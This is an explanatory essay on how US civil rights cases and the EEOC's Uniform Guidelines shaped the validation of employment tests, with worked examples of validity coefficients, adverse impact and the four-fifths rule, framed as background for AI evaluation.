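# How civil rights litigation reshaped employment testing, and what it suggests for AI evaluation

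## What is an employment test, and how is one shown to work?

An employment test is a standard procedure that gives an employer information about people to help it choose whom to hire, promote or train. The familiar kind is a timed written exam with right and wrong answers, but American courts have extended the term to scored interviews, application forms and requirements such as a diploma. Industrial psychologists (now called industrial-organizational psychologists), who study work and selection, developed most of the methods for building and checking such tests. For half a century, they and their clients decided for themselves how much checking was enough. That ended after 1971, when the Supreme Court decided in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that an employer whose test excluded more Black than white applicants had to show job-relatedness, meaning that the test measured something that mattered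 for the job.

Employment testing offers more than fifty years of evidence about what happens to a science of measurement when courts begin to judge it. That evidence bears on artificial intelligence in two ways. The same law already covers AI tools that employers use to select workers. Developers and governments also evaluate general AI systems, by testing or studying what a system can do, tends to do or might cause. The law does not cover those systems, so employment testing is only an analogy for these evaluations.

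### Testing before 1964

Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg devised a test for choosing motormen on the Boston Elevated Railroad. Willo White, an administrator at the American Psychological Association, described the procedure in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Digest* (1975). Münsterberg analysed the job, listed the abilities it required, wrote a test of those abilities and compared workers' scores with their performance on the job.

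Mass testing began in the army during the First World War, when some 1.75 million men took the Army Alpha, a group intelligence test, or the Beta, its version for men who could not read English, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). By 1923 American buyers could choose among forty intelligence tests. Employers found them less useful than they had hoped. The Council recounts that in the 1920s employment tests failed fairly consistently to predict which workers would do better, and one study found a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success as an executive. Kornhauser and Kingsbury warned in an early book on tests for business that "as patent medicines, tests are dangerous," and declined to print any that were ready for use.

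Many employers still wanted ready-made tests. The Wonderlic Personnel Test, a measure of general mental ability, had 50 questions and a 12-minute time limit. Its publisher, Wonderlic, contrasts this format with intelligence tests that last several hours. In mechanical aptitude tests, applicants looked at drawings of pulleys, gears and levers and predicted how they would behave. A personnel office could buy either kind of test from a publisher and score it with an answer key.

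*Psychological Testing and Industrial Relations* (Hagglund and Thompson, 1969) collects surveys of how many firms used employment tests. In 1954, 43% of the companies in one survey tested applicants for lower-level salaried jobs. A 1960 survey found that more than half of companies used tests for selection, and a 1964 survey of 473 firms put the figure at 80%. These surveys asked different firms about different groups of workers, so the rise from 43% to 80% is not a clean trend. But they show that testing was ordinary business practice by the time Congress debated it.

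None of them counted how many firms had checked that their tests worked. The belief that few had done so rests on testimony from people in the trade. White wrote that most tests used in the Second World War went unvalidated because of the rush, and that harried personnel managers afterwards bought more and more of their tests off the shelf. In 1964 the psychologist Rains Wallace told the American Psychological Association that he and his colleagues let employers turn people away "even though we have no evidence that those rejected are any different" in their potential. Wallace's statement is credible because he was criticizing his own profession, but one man's account is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

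### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose an insurance company wants to hire clerks to type letters, file policies and check the figures on claims. It is considering buying a short test of general ability.

An employer should first check a test's reliability, which is the consistency of its scores. If an applicant gets 35 questions right on Monday and 20 on Thursday, without having learned or forgotten anything in between, neither score is much use. Psychologists often express reliability as the correlation between two sittings of the test, where 1 means that everyone keeps exactly the same relative place. High reliability is not enough. A tape measure gives nearly the same height for a clerk every time, but height has nothing to do with how well the clerk files.

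The harder task is validation, which means gathering evidence that the scores support the company's intended use. By the 1960s, psychologists recognised three main kinds of evidence.

**Criterion evidence** shows whether scores predict performance. The criterion is the outcome the company cares about, such as the number of claims a clerk handles correctly in a week or a supervisor's rating. In a predictive study, the company tests all its applicants, hires them all, and compares their scores with the criterion some months later. *Testing for Special Skills in Employment* (1976), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, explains that hiring everyone matters because a company that hires only the high scorers never finds out how the low scorers would have done.

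Few businesses will hire people they expect to fail just to find out whether a test predicts performance. The usual substitute is a concurrent study, in which the company tests its current clerks and compares their scores with their current performance. This takes days instead of months, but these clerks have had training that applicants lack, and the weakest have already left. *Employment Psychology*, an early manual, warned that experienced workers could be "much too uniform in ability" for such an experiment. It added that a firm might have too few of them, and that managers disliked the expense of taking people off their work. If hardly any of the current clerks are Black, the study also provides little evidence about how the test works for Black applicants.

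**Content evidence** is evidence that a test samples the work itself. For the insurance clerks, an analyst would list the tasks of the job, note which ones matter most and draw the test from those, such as typing a letter or checking a column of figures. A test that merely looks relevant does not qualify, because the evidence depends on the analysis of the job. The company's general ability test could hardly be justified this way, since word puzzles are not part of a clerk's work. Content evidence supports a pass mark better than it supports a ranking, a limit that matters later in court. The *Duke* note gives the example of a school board that tests would-be history teachers on their history. The board can reasonably require a minimum of knowledge, but the applicant who knows the most history may not be the best teacher.

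**Construct evidence** is evidence that a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. "Clerical aptitude" is a construct, an idea psychologists use to explain why some people do well at a range of related tasks. Nobody can observe it directly, and naming a test after it doesn't show that the test measures it. White gives the example of a supposed test of manual dexterity that really measures how well people read the instructions. To gather construct evidence, a researcher predicts how high and low scorers should differ on other measures, then checks those predictions, usually over several studies. The insurance company would still need some reason to think the trait matters for its clerks.

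All this evidence is about a particular use of a test. A typing test that picks typists well may be worthless for picking their supervisors. If a publisher's brochure describes a test only as "validated", the reader can't tell which use the evidence supports.

Even a very good study can mislead if it uses the wrong criterion, as military psychologists learned in the Second World War. The Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training with no aptitude requirement, which is the ideal predictive design. The National Research Council reports that every man in the lowest score band washed out, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest. Navy psychologists tried to find out whether such tests also picked good combat pilots. They asked experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not. None of the tests that predicted success in training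 predicted these choices to any marked degree, and the Army's combat studies had similar results. The comparison may explain some of that failure, since it covered only men who had passed training and relied on comrades' opinions, which are a rough gauge of skill. Even so, a test that is excellent at predicting an easily recorded outcome can still be poor at predicting the one that matters. Civilian employers mostly used supervisors' ratings as their criterion. These were cheap, but measurement experts had always distrusted them.

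### What a coefficient of 0.30 means

A criterion study produces a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Unreliable measurement of either one lowers the coefficient. In the standard theory, it cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a test with a reliability of 0.90, checked against supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.50, could reach at most 0.67.

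Take a coefficient of 0.30, and assume that scores and performance both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. The share of people in the top half on the test who are also in the top half on performance is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.597,

or about 60%. A coin toss would give 50%. If 200 people applied to the insurance company and it could see how all of them would perform, the result would look like this:

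| | Top half on performance | Bottom half on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Top half on the test | 60 | 40 |
| Bottom half on the test | 40 | 60 |

A company that hires the 100 top scorers gets ten more good clerks than it would by lottery, and the test takes only a few minutes per applicant. The advantage per hire grows when there are fewer vacancies. With only 20, hiring the top scorers would yield about 14 people from the top half on performance, compared with 10 by lottery.

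The same numbers look worse for the applicants. When the company hires 100 of the 200 applicants, the test misplaces 80 people. The company hires 40 who perform in the bottom half and rejects 40 who would have performed in the top half. With 20 vacancies, about 86 of the 180 rejected applicants would have been in the top half. Most of them would have missed out under any method because there were only 20 jobs, but their scores are weak evidence that they were unqualified. Employers have little reason to notice these errors because, as White observed, companies that select on merit try to avoid hiring people who will do badly and worry less about the people they wrongly turn away.

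Edwin Ghiselli, an industrial psychologist who reviewed the period's validity studies, reached a similar view of tests in general. Hagglund and Thompson quote his conclusion that not even an optimist could claim "a high degree of accuracy" for tests, though they could still have considerable practical value in most situations.

### Title VII and the Tower amendment

A test's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Psychologists had known for years that Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower, on average, than white applicants on tests that relied on verbal skill, and that women scored lower than men on some mechanical tests. The civil rights lawyer Patrick Patterson reviews that evidence in a chapter of Gifford's *Test Policy and the Politics of Opportunity Allocation* (1989). A procedure's adverse impact is the measured gap between the rates at which different groups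 pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that one group's average score is half a standard deviation below another's. A pass mark set at the higher group's average would pass 50% of that group and about 31% of the other. Federal agencies later adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, for deciding when such a gap is large enough to matter. A test can have adverse impact, validity, both or neither.

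Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination in employment, made it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". It also barred employers from classifying workers in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities. The law did not mention adverse impact. The phrase "tend to deprive" seems to refer to effects, but the sentence containing it ends with the same "because of" condition. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to administer the law, but at first the agency had no power to enforce it.

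A company that gives a test in order to keep Black workers out is plainly acting because of race. The harder case is a company that gives the same test, with the same result, because it wants capable clerks. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, the second company has not broken it, but if the law also covers unequal effects, both companies have to justify the test. Lawyers came to call the theory behind the broader reading disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent.

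Both kinds of company probably existed. Patterson cites an account that EEOC officials knew many firms had introduced tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, once they could no longer legally restrict Black workers' opportunities. That is an enforcement agency's impression, not a count, and testing was also spreading for other reasons. Of 522 firms with testing programs in 1947, 203 had started them during the war years. Rothschild and Werden (1979), in *Testing Cases under Title VII*, thought that prejudice and the pursuit of efficiency both mattered less in practice than a third explanation, which is that businesses follow routines that seem to work but that nobody can rigorously justify. A firm that bought an off-the-shelf test and never validated it fits this description well. Rothschild and Werden considered following such routines a sensible way to run a complicated organisation, and warned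 that a duty to document every practice would be a heavy burden.

Congress anticipated the problem because of a case in Illinois. Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job at Motorola, had taken a short general intelligence test. The company claimed that he had failed but could not produce his test paper. In February 1964 a hearing examiner for the state's fair employment commission found that he had probably passed. The examiner also ordered Motorola to stop using the test, saying that its norms came from "advantaged groups". The state commission did not uphold that part of the ruling, but opponents of the federal bill quoted it at length as a sign of what was to come.

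The bill's managers in the Senate, Clifford Case and Joseph Clark, replied in a memorandum that an employer "may set his qualifications as high as he likes" and hire on test performance, even where some groups did better than others. John Tower, a Republican from Texas, wanted that in the statute. The first amendment he proposed would have fully protected any professionally developed ability test that an employer designed for placement decisions and gave to everyone regardless of race. The Senate rejected it 49 to 38 on 11 June 1964 (Voteview, *Key Vote 88th Congress*). Case conceded in the debate that an employer could use a test as a pretext.

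Tower's second version passed by voice vote and became section 703(h) of the Act. It allows an employer to act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test" if the test is not "designed, intended, or used to discriminate" because of race or another protected trait. Two of its phrases were open to dispute. The section does not define "professionally developed", which could mean merely that a qualified person wrote the test, or that someone had shown that it worked for the job in question. "Used to discriminate" could repeat "intended", or it could cover something more, perhaps the use of a test that excludes people for no good reason. The Senate had held no committee hearings that might have clarified the wording. Rothschild and Werden concluded that Congress had left the matter to the courts, without indicating whether an employer would have to prove its test legitimate or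 a rejected applicant would have to prove it a pretext.

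## How did courts come to demand proof that tests are job-related?

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the case that settled who bore the burden of proof, began at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, the plant had five departments, and until 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers only in the Labor department. The best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. *Strangers in Paradise* (Blumrosen, 1972) gives the hourly rates as up to $1.55 in Labor and $1.69 to $3.65 in the white departments.

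In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma from anyone it hired into a department other than Labor. White workers who already held those jobs without a diploma kept them and continued to earn promotions. In 1965 the company stopped confining Black workers to Labor, but it required a diploma to transfer out. On 2 July, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new applicants for the other departments to pass two tests, the Wonderlic and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test.

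The diploma rule also held back some white workers in the least attractive of the white departments. After they protested, the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing both tests. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Duke Power never studied whether either requirement was related to the work. A vice president testified that the company had simply judged that the requirements would improve the quality of its workforce.

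### A statistic from another company

Accounts of *Griggs* often report that 58% of white candidates passed the tests and only 6% of Black candidates did. Those figures appear in a footnote to the opinion and describe a different employer. Burger took them from a December 1966 EEOC decision, which Blumrosen reprints, about a paper company with some 2,465 workers. There, 94 white and 17 Black employees had taken tests to transfer into better jobs, and 58 white employees and one Black employee had passed. The white pass rate was therefore 62%, so the 58% looks like a slip, and the 6% represents one person. The company's tests included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, but also a second intelligence test and an arithmetic test.

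For the diploma requirement, the Supreme Court relied on the 1960 census, which showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Its opinion gives no pass rates for Duke Power's own workers. The appeals court judges had agreed that white workers did far better on the requirements, and the Supreme Court did not examine the point further.

Such figures are easy to misread. Blumrosen wrote that the Wonderlic "screened out nine times as many blacks" as whites, but on the EEOC's percentages, Black employees were only a little over twice as likely to fail (94% against 42%). White employees were nearly ten times as likely to pass. A lawyer can make the same gap look large or moderate by choosing whether to compare pass rates or failure rates.

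### How the EEOC's guidelines reached the Court

In 1966, Blumrosen, who headed the EEOC's Office of Conciliations, and his deputy, Ken Holbert, went to Louisiana to persuade the paper company's managers to drop or change their tests. The managers replied that tests of general ability had given them a capable workforce and that they would give up the tests only if forced to. The EEOC had no power to force them. On the flight home, the two men concluded that persuasion was useless until the agency officially stated what the law required.

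EEOC staff consulted outside testing specialists and wrote guidelines, which the agency issued on 24 August 1966. The guidelines interpreted the Tower amendment's phrase "professionally developed ability test" to mean a test that "fairly measures the knowledge or skills required by the particular job", or by a class of jobs. A test did not qualify just because an expert had written it. For the details, the EEOC endorsed the testing standards that psychologists' associations had published. In December it applied the guidelines to the Louisiana company and found no evidence that anyone had properly validated the tests for the jobs there.

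The EEOC issued fuller guidelines in August 1970, about a month after the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Griggs*. The agency told employers to have data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior", which is the kind of evidence a psychologist's criterion study produces. But the guidelines were only the agency's reading of the statute. The EEOC had not issued them through the formal procedures for making regulations, so their force depended on whether judges would defer to them.

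### Two defeats and a dissent

Thirteen of Duke Power's Black workers complained to the EEOC in March 1966 and sued in October. Their lawyers came from the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which was bringing such cases across the South, and from a small Charlotte firm that worked with it. Belton (2005), one of those lawyers, recalls in *Title VII at Forty* that the trial took less than a day. The plaintiffs' testing expert could not attend, and his replacement, the industrial psychologist Richard Barrett, flew in from New York the day before he testified. According to Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the record on testing was so thin that some of the Fund's allies later advised against taking the case to the Supreme Court.

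The lawyers' main difficulty was legal, because they could not easily prove why Duke Power had adopted the tests, and Title VII did not define "discriminate". They looked for a theory that did not depend on motive, and found their best support in the clause against classifying workers in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities. Belton adds that the team worried greatly that white southern juries might decide their cases.

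Judge Eugene Gordon ruled for the company in September 1968. In January 1970 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the tests by two votes to one, reasoning that Title VII allowed them if the company had no discriminatory purpose.

Judge Simon Sobeloff's dissent turned out to matter more than the ruling. He drew on voting cases in which southern officials had registered white voters under lax rules, then adopted strict ones that applied equally to everybody. Courts struck down the strict rules because they "froze" the white voters' earlier advantage. Sobeloff argued that Duke Power had done the same with jobs, since its white workers had got theirs without a test. If a requirement shut out Black workers, he argued, the company had to show a business necessity for it, which meant showing that it was related to job performance.

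### What Griggs decided

On 8 March 1971 the Supreme Court adopted Sobeloff's approach by eight votes to none. Burger wrote that Title VII covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intentions did not excuse them. If a requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers, the employer had to show that it bore "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power had not shown this, and employees who had never met its new requirements were doing the work satisfactorily. Burger concluded that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". He also accepted the EEOC's interpretation of the Tower amendment, saying the interpretation was "entitled to great deference".

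The ruling placed the burden of proof on the employer but did not make clear how much the employer had to prove. Burger used "business necessity", "manifest relationship" and "a reasonable measure of job performance" interchangeably, although they are different standards. A test with a validity coefficient of 0.30 is related to performance, but few companies would need it to stay in business. The opinion also did not specify what kind of study would be good enough, because Duke Power had not done one.

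The published opinion also left open whether a company could test new workers for jobs to which it might later promote them. According to notes from the Justices' private conference, which Garrow cites, Burger thought an employer "has a right to test for more than a particular job".

### Did Congress mean to protect tests?

Critics have long objected that the Court rewrote the statute. They could cite the assurances of the bill's managers, the Tower amendment, and another section of the Act that allowed courts to order remedies when an employer had "intentionally" engaged in an unlawful practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Justices that the EEOC was deliberately stretching the law "without going back to Congress" and counting on judges to defer to it. Blumrosen's later account of the flight from Louisiana supports the Chamber's view of how the guidelines came about, but the EEOC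 could have wanted a particular result and still read the law correctly.

Burger based his answer on the amendment's history. The Senate had rejected Tower's first version after Senator Case warned that it would protect a professionally designed test "whether it was a good test or not". It accepted the second version after Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had opposed the first, called it consistent with the purpose of Title VII. Burger found it "inescapable" that Congress wanted tests to be job-related.

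That was too strong, though the first vote suggests that senators did not want to protect every professional test. Case said he feared that discrimination could continue "under the guise of compliance", which sounds like a worry about pretexts, and none of the passages Burger quoted mentions a duty to validate tests. The "tend to deprive" clause better supports the Court's reading.

Later Congresses did more to settle the matter. In 1972 Congress gave the EEOC power to sue private employers and extended Title VII to state and local governments. The House committee's report on those amendments, which Belton quotes, cited *Griggs* as a striking example of how discrimination works. The report is poor evidence of what the 1964 Congress meant, but it shows that legislators knew about the ruling and still chose to strengthen the Act. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, and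 since then the objection has mostly been about how the rule began.

Another complaint, made by the legal scholar Donald Horowitz and quoted by Garrow, is that the Court decided the validity of testing for all employers in a case where the employer's own motives looked suspicious. In the Court's next testing case, the company had at least hired a psychologist.

### Half a day at the paper mill

The Albemarle Paper Company's mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, had about 650 workers and reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to pass the Wonderlic and the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence. The company adopted the national norm of 18 as its pass mark on the Wonderlic without checking whether that score suited the work. Some white employees in senior jobs later scored as low as 8 on the test.

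According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the company hired an industrial psychologist four months before the trial to validate its tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. They gathered the test scores of 105 current workers, four of them Black, in ten job groups, mostly near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors, who had not seen the scores, ranked the workers in each group against one another. The psychologist then correlated the scores with the rankings. The correlation was statistically significant in three groups for the Beta and in seven for at least one form of the Wonderlic.

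The trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job-related. The Supreme Court rejected it, for four reasons:

- The results were an "odd patchwork". In four groups one form of the Wonderlic worked and the other did not, although the two were supposed to be interchangeable. Nobody had analysed the jobs, so there was no basis for applying a result from one job to another.
- The company had asked supervisors who "did a better job", without saying what that meant. They might all have used different standards.
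- The workers in the study were mostly in senior jobs, but the company used the tests to choose beginners. A good score among senior workers did not show what a beginner needed.
- The workers in the study were experienced and nearly all white. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

Psychologists had made similar criticisms of hurried studies for decades, but now an employer could lose a lawsuit because its study fell short of good professional practice. The American Psychological Association's standards had shaped the EEOC's guidelines, and the Court measured Albemarle's study against those guidelines. The Court also warned that judges should look very carefully at any study that an interested party controlled as a trial approached.

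The first of the four criticisms is weaker than the others. The Court inferred from the patchwork of results that the jobs probably differed in the skills they needed. But 105 workers in ten groups is only about ten per group, and with ten people a correlation has to reach roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.30 in every group, a study of ten people would miss it about seven times out of eight. Chance could therefore have produced much of the patchwork even if the jobs had been alike. The study was still too weak to support the tests, but it was also poor evidence that the tests worked in some jobs and failed in others.

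In that decision, the U.S. Supreme Court also held that workers who proved discrimination should normally receive the pay they had lost, even if the employer had acted in good faith, so relying on weak evidence for a test could be expensive. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, feared that applying the guidelines rigidly would leave employers to choose between an impossibly expensive study and hiring by quota. Burger, who wrote *Griggs*, dissented from the testing part of the ruling because he thought the Court gave the guidelines too much weight.

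### The three-step burden

*Albemarle* also set out the order of proof that courts still follow. Suppose 60% of white applicants but only 30% of Black applicants pass the insurance company's test for clerks.

1. **Impact.** A rejected applicant has to show that the test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicants. Here the Black pass rate is half the white rate, well below the four-fifths mark. If the numbers are large enough to rule out chance, the applicant has made this case.
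2. **Job-relatedness.** The company then has to prove that the test is related to the job, perhaps with a study showing that high scorers process more claims correctly. If it cannot, it loses, whatever its motives were.
3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** If the company succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another procedure, such as a filing exercise, would serve the company's needs with less effect on Black applicants.

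In 1975 the Court treated a good alternative as evidence that the employer was using its test as a pretext. The 1991 Act went further. As an EEOC guide explains, the applicant wins if such an alternative exists and the employer refuses to adopt it, so an employer can lose even if its test is valid.

### Training scores and the "bottom line"

The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with a careless criterion in *Albemarle*, but it still had to decide which criteria would count. The police department in Washington, D.C., gave recruits a written test of verbal ability called Test 21. Black applicants who failed it sued under the Constitution, since Title VII did not yet cover government employers. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, and that Title VII involves a "more probing" review. From then on, people who objected to a test's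 effects had to rely on Title VII.

The Court also found that Test 21 would have satisfied standards like those of Title VII anyway, because it predicted how recruits did in police training. The trial judge had ruled that the department did not need to show any link between test scores and performance as a police officer. Psychologists had filed briefs on this question. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, quoted an assessment that there was little evidence of how the police training school's exams related to its training, or how the training related to police work. Test 21 might have predicted only how recruits scored on other written tests.

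Brennan's concern was reasonable, since the wartime pilot tests had predicted performance in training far better than performance in combat. Training performance is still a sensible criterion if recruits have to learn something there that they will need later, but the department had not shown that they did. Its recruiting record probably helped its case. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that 44% of new recruits were Black, in line with the share of Black people among those in their twenties in the recruiting area.

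In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer argued that good overall promotion numbers should excuse a test that hadn't been shown to be job-related. Connecticut used a written exam as the first hurdle for promotion to welfare supervisor. According to the appeals court's opinion (on Justia), the state lowered the pass mark to 65 because a mark of 70 would have failed a disproportionate number of Black candidates. Still, only 26 of 48 Black candidates passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that 23% of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 14% of white candidates.

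The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this "bottom line" gave the state no defence. Winnie Teal and the three other employees who sued had been eliminated at the first step, and other Black candidates' success did not help them. An employer therefore had to be able to justify each pass-or-fail step that had an adverse impact, even if its final numbers were balanced.

Courts made similar demands of tests in schools. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal judge in San Francisco barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educably mentally retarded" without his approval, because nobody had validated the tests for that purpose. Bersoff (1984), in *Social and Legal Influences on Test Development and Usage*, argues that the case was really about the classes, which the judge called "dead-end", and that psychologists were wrong to see it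 as an attack on IQ tests. In 1980, a judge in Chicago upheld the same kind of test. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), which concerned a test that Florida students had to pass to receive a high school diploma, the appeals court required the state to show that its schools had taught the material. This was a demand for content evidence, except that the test had to sample lessons instead of a job.

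### Interviews and supervisors' judgment

By the 1980s, employers in much of the country could avoid all these demands by not using a test. Some federal appeals courts applied *Griggs* only to objective requirements, such as exams and diplomas, and required proof of intent to discriminate when someone challenged interviews or supervisors' opinions. Rose (1988), in *Subjective Employment Practices*, counted at least 23 appeals court decisions on the question in eight years, with conflicting results. David Rose had run the Justice Department's employment discrimination litigation for most of that period.

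Clara Watson, a Black employee of a bank in Fort Worth, Texas, applied four times for promotion to supervisor. All the bank's supervisors were white, and they decided whom to promote without written criteria. They also rated employees on qualities such as alertness, ambition and appearance. Black people made up 21% of the bank's job applicants but received under 5% of offers. Black employees had lower ratings and earned $46 a month less than white employees in comparable positions. A vice president testified that Black employees performed just as well, but could not explain their lower ratings.

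The bank and its supporters, including the federal government, argued that no one could validate a supervisor's judgment at reasonable cost. They warned that employers who could not defend their decisions would hire by quota to avoid disparities between groups. Watson's side answered that if judgment were exempt, employers would use it to avoid lawsuits. The American Psychological Association told the Court that subjective procedures could be validated too.

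In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court agreed unanimously that disparate impact covers subjective decisions. If it did not, an employer could escape the duty to validate an exam by replacing it with an unstructured interview. But the Justices divided over what employers would have to prove. Four of them, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, took the worry about quotas seriously and wrote that employers did not always need formal validation studies and that the burden of persuading the court should stay with the worker throughout.

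### Who loses when the evidence is thin

A year later that position won a majority in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where most of the unskilled workers were not white and most workers in the better jobs were. The Court held, by five votes to four, that workers had to identify the particular practice that caused a gap. The employer then had only to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The practice did not have to be essential to the business. Garrow describes the new standard as far more deferential than business necessity.

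The burden of proof matters because validation evidence is often inconclusive. If the insurance company tested 60 clerks and found a correlation of 0.15 between their scores and supervisors' ratings, the test might have a modest real value or none, and the study would be too small to show which. The company would probably lose under *Griggs*, which required it to prove the relationship, and probably win under *Wards Cove*, which required the applicant to disprove it. *Wards Cove* therefore gave such a company much less reason to pay for a better study.

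The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed this part of *Wards Cove*. Once workers show that a particular practice has a disparate impact, the employer must "demonstrate" that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Act defines "demonstrates" to include the burden of persuasion. Workers must still identify the particular practice, unless the parts of the employer's process cannot be separated for analysis. The Act did not define business necessity, but Congress said that it meant the concept in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It therefore remained unclear how strong the link between a test and a job had to be. The Act also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race.

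In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), by contrast, the employer wanted to abandon its test. New Haven, Connecticut, had paid a consultant to analyse the jobs of fire lieutenants and captains and write promotion exams based on them. Black candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and none scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had done well, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued.

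The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself intentional discrimination, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Beyond a large gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The legal scholar Brodin opens his critique, *Ricci v DeStefano*, with a passage from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, in which she complained that the majority "barely acknowledges" *Griggs*.

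An employer with doubts about an exam now had good reason to resolve them before anyone took it. Rejected candidates could sue over the exam's impact if the employer used it without adequate validation, and successful candidates could sue if the employer cancelled it after seeing the scores because of the racial gap.

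## What did the federal testing rules require, and why are they being withdrawn?

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) gave employers an official manual for resolving doubts about an exam in advance. The EEOC adopted the Guidelines on 25 August 1978 together with the Departments of Justice and Labor and the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring. The government had two different sets of guidelines until then, as the EEOC's notice of adoption acknowledged, and the agencies wanted one set for both private companies and the government's own hiring. The Guidelines are the agencies' interpretation of Title VII, not a statute. They still appear to be in force in early December 2026, but the Justice Department has declared them unconstitutional and the EEOC is preparing to withdraw them.

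The Guidelines cover any test or other procedure that an employer uses as a basis for employment decisions, including hiring, promotion, demotion, retention, and selection for training or transfers that lead to any of these. An unscored interview counts as a procedure, so in 1978 the agencies took the same position on subjective judgment that the Supreme Court reached ten years later in *Watson*. The Guidelines do not cover recruiting or seniority systems. Age and disability discrimination fall under other laws.

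### Adverse impact as the trigger

An employer had to validate a procedure only if it had adverse impact. The agencies encouraged all employers to use valid procedures, but an employer could ignore that advice without breaking any rule if every group passed its test at similar rates.

This has odd results. Suppose the insurance company chose its clerks by lottery. A lottery can't predict how well people file, but it would select from each group at roughly the same rate, so the company wouldn't have to show the government any evidence that it worked. If the company instead used an excellent typing test, and men passed it at half the rate of women, it would have to provide a full study. Title VII bans discrimination but doesn't ban bad tests as such, so an applicant who loses a job because of a useless test has no claim under these rules if the test excludes every group equally.

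An employer whose test has adverse impact can comply by validating the test or by switching to a procedure that removes the impact. The new procedure should be "as job related as possible", but the employer does not have to validate it. Much of the later argument about the Guidelines concerns how tempting it is to switch.

The agencies first check the selection process as a whole. If the final numbers show no adverse impact, they ordinarily don't examine the separate steps. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*, but the provision stayed in the Guidelines because it limited only the agencies' own enforcement. An employer could therefore satisfy the EEOC and still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant. Even when the overall numbers show no adverse impact, the agencies will examine a single step if it helps keep workers in jobs to which an employer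 once assigned them by race, or if courts have found that kind of requirement unrelated to similar jobs, as with some height and weight rules.

### The four-fifths rule at work

The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose the insurance company hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.50, far below the rule's threshold of 0.80. If the company had filled the same 60 jobs with 42 white and 18 Black applicants, the rates would have been 52.5% and 45%, and the ratio of 0.86 would have met the rule. The company might reach that ratio by using a better test, or by considering applicants' race, which Title VII forbids.

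A statistician would usually approach the gap differently, by asking how often chance would produce one at least this large if both groups had the same underlying prospects. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the rate for everyone together. By convention a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction less than one time in twenty. For the insurance company z is 3.1, so both methods point the same way. They often do not:

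| Hired from each group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 | 0.50 | Fails | 3.1 | Yes |
| 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 0.75 | Fails | 0.7 | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | Passes | 2.8 | Yes |

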